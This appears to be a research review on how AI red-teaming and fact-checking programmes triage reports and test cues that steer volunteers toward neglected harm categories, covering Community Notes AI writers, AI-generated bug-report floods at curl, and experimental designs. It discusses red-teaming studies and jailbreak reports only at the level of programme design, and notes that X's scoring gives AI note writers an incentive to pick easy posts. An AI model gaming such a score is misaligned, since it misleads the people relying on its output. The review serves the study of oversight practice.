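Reserving places can delay urgent reports and push others out of the batch. If Cyber 2 describes an attack that criminals are already using, reviewing the reports in reserved places first delays its review from Monday afternoon to Wednesday morning. Reviewing them later avoids this delay, but Cyber 3 still drops out of the batch. But votes are a poor guide to urgency. If the urgent report is Medical 1, about a chatbot that tells parents the wrong dose, reviewers reach it by Wednesday if places are reserved and never reach it otherwise.

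Reserving time for other categories delays urgent reports more when many arrive together. A team that reviews ten reports a day can clear 20 urgent reports about cyberattacks in two days. If it sets aside 40% of each day for other categories, it needs three and a third days. The developer could let reviewers use reserved time for urgent reports and make it up within the month, but somebody would have to record the hours owed, or the other categories would lose their reserved time in the first busy week.

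### AI note writers and the demand for ratings

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that people and AI both write notes but only people rate them. X works this way, so AI writers add notes to the queue without adding reviewers. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), by the American think tank R Street, covers the first seven months of AI note writing, from September 2025 to March 2026. R Street found that 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. The table gives R Street's main results and the number of ratings per note, calculated from its totals.

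| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Ratings per note written | 55 | 81 |
| Ratings per published note | 304 | 908 |
| Published: politics | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Published: war and conflict | 13.2% | 7.1% |
| Published: celebrity and entertainment | 22.2% | 11.2% |
| Published: satire and jokes | 25.9% | 6.6% |

R Street concludes that AI notes use raters' time about three times as efficiently as human-written notes. Their higher publication rate accounts for a factor of two. The rest comes from each AI note receiving fewer ratings, which may only mean that fewer people saw it.

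The comparison also makes the AI writers look better than it should. About 17.6% of human notes argued that a post was not misleading, and AI accounts wrote none of these. If X published none of them, it published about 10.9% of the other human notes. The choice of posts probably matters too, since Li and Bakker's AI notes did worse than human notes on the same posts, though they came from only one AI writer, which usually wrote later than the humans.

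X gives AI accounts a reason to choose posts on which raters will agree. According to Miller and colleagues, X scores each account by subtracting the notes that raters rejected from those it published, then dividing by the number of notes. An account that scores 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% can submit 500. One version of the score leaves out unresolved notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that accounts are not penalized for writing about obscure posts. But the largest AI writer, which X runs, filters out many obscure posts because they are unlikely to get enough ratings.

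AI and human writers also cover different things. In R Street's data, AI accounts reported manipulated media in 39.4% of their notes, compared with 13.3% for people, and rarely addressed cryptocurrency scams. Raters who found an AI note unhelpful most often said that it was not needed (50.6% of cases, compared with 42.4% for human notes). R Street estimates that raters spent 6,900 hours on these judgements.

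R Street's figures on scale are already out of date. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 41% of all notes and 52% of published ones, while using only 22% of ratings. It saves raters' time partly by deleting notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. This lets a few early raters decide whether a note is deleted, but leaving bad notes in the queue can also do harm. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes a proposed note that wrongly claimed a broadcaster's video of a protest was from 2017. X never published the note, but screenshots spread and a US senator repeated the claim.

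R Street estimates that 7,040 AI notes lacked enough ratings for a decision and that 6,193 of them would have become public if raters had reached them. The second figure is probably far too high. R Street assumed that these notes would succeed as often as notes that reached a verdict, about 88% of the time, but that rate leaves out notes stalled by disagreement between raters. Based on R Street's percentages, about 15,500 notes stalled this way. Counting them as failures lowers the success rate to 26%, so about 1,800 of the 7,040 notes would have become public.

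R Street suggests using raters' time better by sending them first to notes by writers with good records, much as X's notifications already do for top writers. On its own, this would favour people who write about subjects on which raters readily agree, and a newcomer who wrote about a neglected subject would have no record. X could reduce both problems by comparing writers only with others who write about the same subject and by reserving some ratings for newcomers.

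### Whether AI writers can cover what nobody requests

X's developer guide says that AI writers search for "eligible" posts but does not define the term. Early AI writers, such as the one in Nathan Young's *World's First AI Community Note*, could work only on requested posts. Miller and colleagues report that X had loosened this restriction by June 2026. The widest feed required only one informal signal of demand, and the next widest required one formal request.

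AI writers therefore no longer need a formal request, but they still depend on some sign of demand. New accounts depend on it most, because they can use only the narrowest feed. To use the others, an account must have written at least 100 notes and met X's standards for success. For the widest feed, it also needs at least 100 more published notes than rejected ones in the past 90 days. AI accounts other than X's own writer used the narrowest feed to find 64% of the posts they wrote about.

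Even the widest feed included only 73.4% of the posts on which people had written a helpful note. On the rest, X had not detected enough demand to bring in an AI writer, but a contributor still noticed something worth correcting. Similarly, a chatbot developer that used customer complaints to direct automated testers could test the complaints thoroughly and still miss a wrong dose that no parent had recognised as wrong.

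### When AI-written bug reports overwhelm reviewers

Software maintainers ran short of reviewers when AI made security reports easy to write. The best-documented case is curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, dates the project's first bounties through HackerOne to April 2019. About 15% of reports had been valid over the long term, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), but only 5% were valid in 2025, when the project received a record number. Reviewers had to read about 20 reports to find one real flaw, up from about seven.

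LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, described several remedies that Stenberg tried. A form asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banned users could return the next day with new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. Stenberg ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, and the project began taking unpaid reports through the code-sharing site GitHub, as TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reported.

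The reports improved so much, without falling in number, that the maintainers were soon spending several hours a day on good ones. According to *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes et al., 2026), Stenberg had found by October 2026 that invented flaws had largely disappeared from the reports. Accurate AI-assisted reports still arrived in large numbers, and many were repetitive and hundreds of lines long.

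Ending payments may have discouraged the worst reports, but AI tools were also improving. Linux kernel maintainers have likewise seen better reports and partly credit AI, which suggests that the tools caused much of the improvement.

A clear, well-organised report used to suggest careful work, but *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) explains that anyone can now produce one. This makes reports harder to sort, and reviewers spend less time spotting obvious nonsense and more time checking whether a plausible flaw is real.

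Google went further on 1 October 2026 and paused submissions of product flaws to its bounty programme for open-source software. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) cites the programme's rules, which record the pause, and the security news site BleepingComputer linked it to a surge of AI spam. A pause relieves reviewers immediately, but it also shuts out unusual and important reports.

*Copilot or Culprit?* examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects and found that reports of bugs discovered by AI received less follow-up. Maintainers may distrust these reports, or the bugs may matter less. The maintainers also increasingly use AI to investigate code and recommend fixes, which adds review capacity. But if AI tools find some kinds of flaw much more easily than others, those kinds could still fill the queue. A chatbot developer could reserve review time for reports from people without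 automated tools, so that a nurse's account of a wrong dose would not wait behind thousands of machine-generated jailbreaks.

### Deciding what to review first

Most organisers want to start with the most severe problems, but they cannot be sure how severe a problem is until somebody has examined it. The submitter's own label is little help, since, as Stenberg said of security reports, "every report is labeled critical". Reviewers can also disagree, and *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) attributes inconsistent judgements partly to differences in expertise.

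Reviewers can rank reports better by multiplying the likely harm by the chance that the report is genuine. Suppose a critical flaw does 10 units of harm and a moderate one does 3. If 5% of the reports labelled critical are genuine, compared with 50% of those labelled moderate, the expected harm is 0.5 units for a critical report and 1.5 for a moderate one. Reviewers should then read the moderate reports first. The critical reports would come first only if a critical flaw did more than 30 units of harm. This method can mislead when a category is new, because nobody knows what share of its reports are genuine.

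Merging duplicate reports saves reviewers from reading repeats, but it discards evidence about how often a failure occurs. Counting duplicates can be worse if the organiser treats the count as a measure of prevalence. Suppose 10,000 users are told a wrong dose and 1% report it, while 1,000 see an offensive joke and 30% report it. That produces 100 reports about doses and 300 about the joke, although the wrong doses are ten times as common. A better approach is to have reviewers read one report of each failure, keep the number and dates of the others, and estimate prevalence from a random sample of conversations.

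Duplicates can also help estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. If one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15 and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. The teams have found 25 of them, so about five remain. The calculation assumes that the teams searched independently. Suppose both had followed the same list of popular jailbreaks and 12 of their flaws had overlapped. The estimate would fall to 25, with two remaining, even if the chatbot had as many flaws as before.

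Rewarding novelty discourages people from sending more versions of a known jailbreak. It works badly if software judges novelty by wording, because AI can easily reword an old report. It can also push reports of failed fixes down the ranking. If a developer fixes a chatbot's dosing errors in March and a parent reports another in May, the report is not novel, but it may be the first sign that the fix has failed.

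Category minimums protect subjects that get few reports, but contributors can exploit them. If reports about medical advice reach a reviewer in a day and reports about cyberattacks take a month, some people will describe a cyberattack as a medical problem because it involved a hospital. Reviewers should check the category before counting a report towards the minimum. They should also record how many reports they confirm, because they could meet a minimum of ten reports about medical advice, find all ten mistaken or invented, and still not know whether the chatbot's medical advice is safe.

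## Testing a cue before relying on it

The most direct way to test whether a cue broadens coverage is to show it to a random half of the volunteers and compare the findings that reviewers confirm from each half. As of December 2026, no AI developer or evaluator appears to have published such a test on human red-teamers. Feffer and colleagues varied the instructions only for simulated attackers, and they caution that simulations cannot replace research with people. Programmes will therefore have to test their own prompts to know whether they work, but most are too small for this two-group comparison.

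### The closest experiments so far

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), Park, Barreto and colleagues asked 71 students on a university course to look for failures in a shopping chatbot. Each student spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes with AI tools that suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. About half used the tools first. Students tried an average of 3.3 kinds of attack with the tools and 2.5 without them.

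Some of that increase probably came from students making more attempts, 310 with the tools and 248 without. As a group, they tried every kind of attack at least once in both conditions, but the tools do seem to have helped the rarest kinds. Four kinds of attack were each tried by three or fewer students without the tools, while every kind was tried by at least four students with them. The number of failure types each student covered barely changed, from 2.4 to 2.6, and chance could explain the difference. The suggestions changed how students attacked the chatbot more than which failures they looked for, which matters to an organiser with a neglected category of harm.

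The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, but the students judged success themselves, and when they used the tools, they saw an AI verdict first. Park and colleagues recommend that future studies also use expert judges who don't know which condition an attack came from.

Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *CulturalTeaming*, randomly assigned 45 people to write questions about culture that chatbots would get wrong, with or without AI assistance that included revision hints. They measured how hard the questions were but did not test whether the hints led people to cover more cultures. Nearly a third of the 252 final questions concerned China. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), 11 professional red-teamers tried different kinds of support in a fixed order, so practice could explain any change.

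### Setting up the test

Suppose a chatbot developer finds that only 5% of red-team reports concern medical advice and wants to add a dashboard panel that features this category. Before anyone sees the panel, the developer should write down the categories, the target share for each, the measure of concentration, the smallest improvement worth having and the test's end date.

A computer then assigns volunteers to see the panel or not, and the dashboard keeps an *exposure log*. For each volunteer, the log records which version of the panel appeared and when, which categories it featured, and whether the volunteer opened it. A code links these entries to the volunteer's reports. Pilarski and Pröllochs had no such log for request alerts on Community Notes, so they had to estimate when each alert appeared by assuming that requests arrived at a constant rate per view.

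The developer should compare everyone assigned to see the panel, including people who ignored it, with everyone assigned to go without it, because volunteers who follow a suggestion may differ from those who don't. In Park and colleagues' study, 21 of the 71 students used none of the suggested attacks, perhaps because they already had ideas of their own.

For each group, the developer calculates the effective number of categories for the typical volunteer and for the group as a whole. To test whether chance could explain a difference between the groups, the developer can reshuffle the volunteers between them thousands of times in software, keeping each person's reports together. If fewer than 5% of the reshuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

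Reviewers should not know which group a report came from. In Park and colleagues' study, students rated 43% of their attempts as high or critical in severity when they had the tools and 14% when they worked alone, but the tools may have influenced the ratings as well as the attacks. If there are too many reports to review them all, the developer should randomly select the same proportion from each group.

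The developer also needs to count reports in the categories that the panel leaves out, because their share of all reports can fall even when their number does not. If volunteers average 9.5 of these reports without the panel and 9.2 with it, the panel may have drawn effort away from those categories.

Displacement is much harder to detect than the gain. If the number of reports per volunteer has a standard deviation of five, reliably detecting a drop from 9.5 to 9.2 would take about 4,400 volunteers in each group. A test that finds no significant displacement may have been too small, so the developer should publish the range of losses consistent with the data.

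### What to randomise

The developer could instead feature a random selection of categories for everyone, or turn the panel off for the whole programme in randomly chosen weeks.

| Randomise by | Main advantage | Main problem | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | Measures individual and group variety directly | The two groups may compete or copy each other | Large programmes where people work separately |
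| Category | Nobody has to go without the panel | Featured categories draw effort from the others, which exaggerates the gain | Programmes with dozens of categories and many volunteers |
| Time period | Competition and copying become part of the result | Few periods, and earlier cues may still have an effect | Cues that lose their influence soon after they disappear |

A test that randomises existing volunteers also leaves out anyone the cue would have recruited. This could be a serious omission for bounties, because Wang and colleagues found that higher rewards redirected existing researchers and attracted talented new ones.

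Randomising by category can overstate a cue's effect. Suppose featured categories gain 30 reports, 20 of which would otherwise have gone to the other categories. The gap between the two sets widens by 50 reports, although the programme gains only 10. This design also needs many categories. With four, there are only six ways to choose two to feature, so even the clearest result could easily be a coincidence.

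### When volunteers affect one another

Statisticians call it *interference* when the treatment given to one person changes another person's results. This can happen in red-teaming because volunteers compete for the same findings. Suppose a chatbot has 20 medical flaws, and the programme credits only the first person to report each one. Without the panel, volunteers would find 10 flaws. If everyone saw the panel and searched twice as hard, they would find 15. In a test where only half saw it, they would find about 13, with 8.6 found by those who saw the panel and 4.3 by the others. The panel would seem to double discoveries, but showing it to everyone would raise them by only half, from 10 to 15.

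Reading each other's reports usually has the opposite effect. A volunteer without the panel who reads about a wrong insulin dose may start looking for similar mistakes. This makes the groups more alike, so the panel looks less useful than it is. A developer has no reason to expect the two kinds of interference to cancel out.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation*, cite research on online marketplaces in which interference caused errors ranging from a third of the true effect to its full size. In their model, customers compete for listings that each accept one booking. Randomising customers works best when they are few relative to listings, and randomising listings works best when customers are plentiful. By analogy, a developer should randomise volunteers when there are far more flaws than they can find, and categories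 when many volunteers are looking for a few flaws. The analogy is loose because two people can report the same flaw.

*Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (Johari, Li and Liskovich, 2020) proposes randomising both sides of a platform at once. The developer would feature a random half of the categories only to a random half of the volunteers. If those volunteers report less than the other volunteers on categories that weren't featured, the panel is probably displacing effort. The French Wikipedia experiment could have measured displacement similarly if the researchers had left a random group of editors without an email.

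The developer can easily prevent some interference during the test by giving each group its own feed of reports and crediting both groups when they find the same flaw. If volunteers work in teams or talk in a shared chat, the developer should assign whole teams rather than individual volunteers, although this leaves fewer independent units to compare.

### Switching the cue on and off

In a *switchback* experiment, the whole programme runs alternately with and without the cue. Everyone competes under the same conditions, so competition no longer distorts the comparison. The main danger is *carryover*, when a cue continues to influence people after it is removed. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes the basic trade-off between frequent switching, which balances the two conditions over time, and longer blocks, which let earlier effects fade.

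*Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) shows when to switch if the experimenter knows how long carryover lasts. For a 12-week test with two weeks of carryover, the developer would flip a fair coin at the start of weeks 1, 5, 7 and 9 to decide whether the panel is on until the next flip. The analysis counts a week only if the two weeks before it had the same condition.

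Four coin flips can produce only 16 different schedules. Even if the real schedule and its mirror image gave the most extreme results, the chance of a result that extreme would be 2 in 16, or 12.5%, so this test could never reach the usual 5% level. Six flips would make that possible, but the test would then take 16 weeks. Collecting thousands of reports would not help, because the limit comes from the number of flips. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) also warns that switchbacks can yield many observations from few independent assignments.

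Switchbacks suit ride-hailing companies because the effect of a temporary price rise typically fades within an hour or two. But a red-teamer who learns that nobody is testing medical advice may remember it for months, so switchbacks are better suited to a cue that matters only while it is visible, such as an alert on a particular post. They could also work for a temporary bonus if the developer keeps the dates secret. Otherwise volunteers might save their medical reports for a bonus week.

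### How many volunteers the test needs

Suppose the developer wants to detect a rise in medical reports from 5% to 8%. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard formula. If every report were independent, each group would need:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.03² = about 1,055 reports

The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm if the panel has no effect, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real.

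Reports by the same volunteer are not independent, because people have favourite subjects. With a within-volunteer correlation of 0.3, someone who has written one medical report has about a 34% chance of writing another next, compared with 5% for volunteers in general. To allow for this, the developer multiplies the required number of reports by 1 + (*n* − 1) × 0.3, where *n* is the number of reports per volunteer. With ten reports each, the multiplier is 3.7, so each group needs about 3,900 reports from 390 volunteers, or 780 volunteers across both groups.

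The table shows how the number of volunteers per group depends on the two assumptions.

| Reports per volunteer | No correlation | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 264 | 343 | 501 |
| 10 | 106 | 200 | 390 |
| 50 | 21 | 124 | 331 |

Four reports per volunteer is realistic for a short session. The 20 participants in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) averaged 4.1 attempts each in about 45 minutes. Recruiting more people helps more than asking each person for more reports. If reports from the same volunteer have a correlation of 0.3, each group needs at least 317 volunteers, however many reports each one writes.

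Rutterford and colleagues warn that the simple multiplier is too low when some people contribute much more than others. If volunteers averaged ten reports but were as uneven as Anthropic's crowdworkers, about 50 of whom made 80% of the attempts, the test would need at least 1,400 volunteers per group. The developer can reduce this number by capping how many reports count from each person. All these figures include only the reports that the test counts. If it counts only confirmed findings and reviewers confirm 40% of submissions, volunteers would need to submit 25 reports each, on average, to produce ten findings each.

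### What a programme with 50 red-teamers can do

With 25 volunteers in each group and ten reports from each, the test could reliably detect the panel's effect only if the panel raised the medical share from 5% to about 21% or more.

The test is more efficient if each person works both with and without the panel, because this removes differences between people from the comparison. Suppose all 50 volunteers write ten reports with the panel and ten without, and half of the volunteers start with the panel. If their preferences stay the same throughout, the smallest rise the test can detect is from 5% to about 9%. If their preferences drift, so that the correlation between a volunteer's reports is 0.3 within a period but 0.2 between periods, the smallest detectable rise is from 5% to about 11%.

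Moerbeek (2024), in *Optimal design of cluster randomized crossover trials with a continuous outcome*, found that when the number of participating groups is fixed, the most precise design uses as many periods as possible and switches each group's condition after every period. The same reasoning applies here if each volunteer's reports are treated as a group. But Moerbeek's model assumes that one condition has no effect on later periods, and volunteers who have seen the panel will remember it after it is removed. The developer could separately compare the volunteers' first periods, when those without the panel had not yet seen it, but this comparison would be much less precise. Records from before the test would also help by providing a baseline measure, which *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* recommends using when there are few groups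 to compare.

Several programmes could also pool their results if they used the same categories and the same cue. The simple comparison would take 16 programmes of 50 people. If each volunteer worked in both conditions, two programmes would be enough with stable preferences, or four with the drift described above. Pooling also helps switchbacks, because two programmes that each flip four coins have 256 possible combinations of schedules instead of 16. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) recommends balancing the conditions across units. Here that would mean having the cue on in about half the programmes at any time, so that a news story about chatbots and medicine would affect both conditions.

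A small programme that only needs more medical testing should probably skip the experiment and assign the work. If 50 volunteers normally write 500 reports, 25 of them about medical advice, the developer can raise the medical share from 5% to 8% by asking five suitable people to switch three reports each to that topic. The developer then only has to check that they did the work well, which takes far less data than estimating how a panel influences all the volunteers' choices.

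### Signs that a cue is failing

If many people follow the cue but reviewers confirm few of their findings, the volunteers may lack the necessary knowledge, or the chatbot may have few flaws of that kind left to find. Suppose the panel raises medical reports from 25 to 40 but confirmed medical findings only from 10 to 11. The developer could pay two or three clinicians to test the same category for a day to see which explanation fits. If the clinicians find many flaws, the programme needs different volunteers more than a better panel.

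When each volunteer covers more categories but the group's effective number falls, the cue is probably sending everyone to the same categories. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who wrote with AI suggestions covered a narrower set of topics as a group than people who wrote without them. The remedy is to vary the suggestions between volunteers, as the French Wikipedia researchers did.

Gains that disappear after review can have several causes, so the developer should check what happened to the missing reports. If reviewers rejected them, the problem is quality. If reviewers merged them, volunteers probably converged on the same few flaws, and the panel should suggest more specific subjects. If nobody read them, the cue may be working well and the review queue needs to change.

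Volunteers may also relabel reports they would have written anyway. A sharp rise in reports labeled medical advice, with an equal fall in the closely related category of self-harm, would suggest relabeling. To check, someone who has not seen the volunteers' labels should re-sort a sample of reports from both groups. A gain that shrinks each period suggests a novelty effect, and the developer should then extend the test before making the panel permanent.

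### What outsiders would need to see

Pilarski and Pröllochs ask X to consider publishing logs of when alerts appeared and how many views posts had at the time. For a red-teaming cue, outsiders would need the exposure log with anonymous codes for volunteers, the rule for assigning people, and the dates of any changes to the cue. They would also need the category, date and outcome of every submission, including those that reviewers rejected, merged or never read, as well as records of attempts that found nothing and the hours people spent. Outsiders cannot tell from confirmed findings alone whether a category is safe or untested.

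The developer should publish the category list and target shares before the test, so outsiders can check that neither changed afterwards. Feffer and colleagues argue that developers should disclose their instructions too. Where the exact wording could help attackers, they suggest describing its main features, such as its length and whether it includes examples. When groups switch between conditions during a test, *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* lists further details to publish, including the number and length of periods, the order of conditions, any gap between them and whether the same people took part throughout.

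Category, date and outcome are enough to measure coverage, so the developer does not need to publish a working jailbreak. Privacy is harder to protect in small programmes. If only one tester writes about medical advice in Portuguese, an anonymous code will not hide that person's identity. The developer could instead give the full log to an independent evaluator and publish only totals for the smallest categories.
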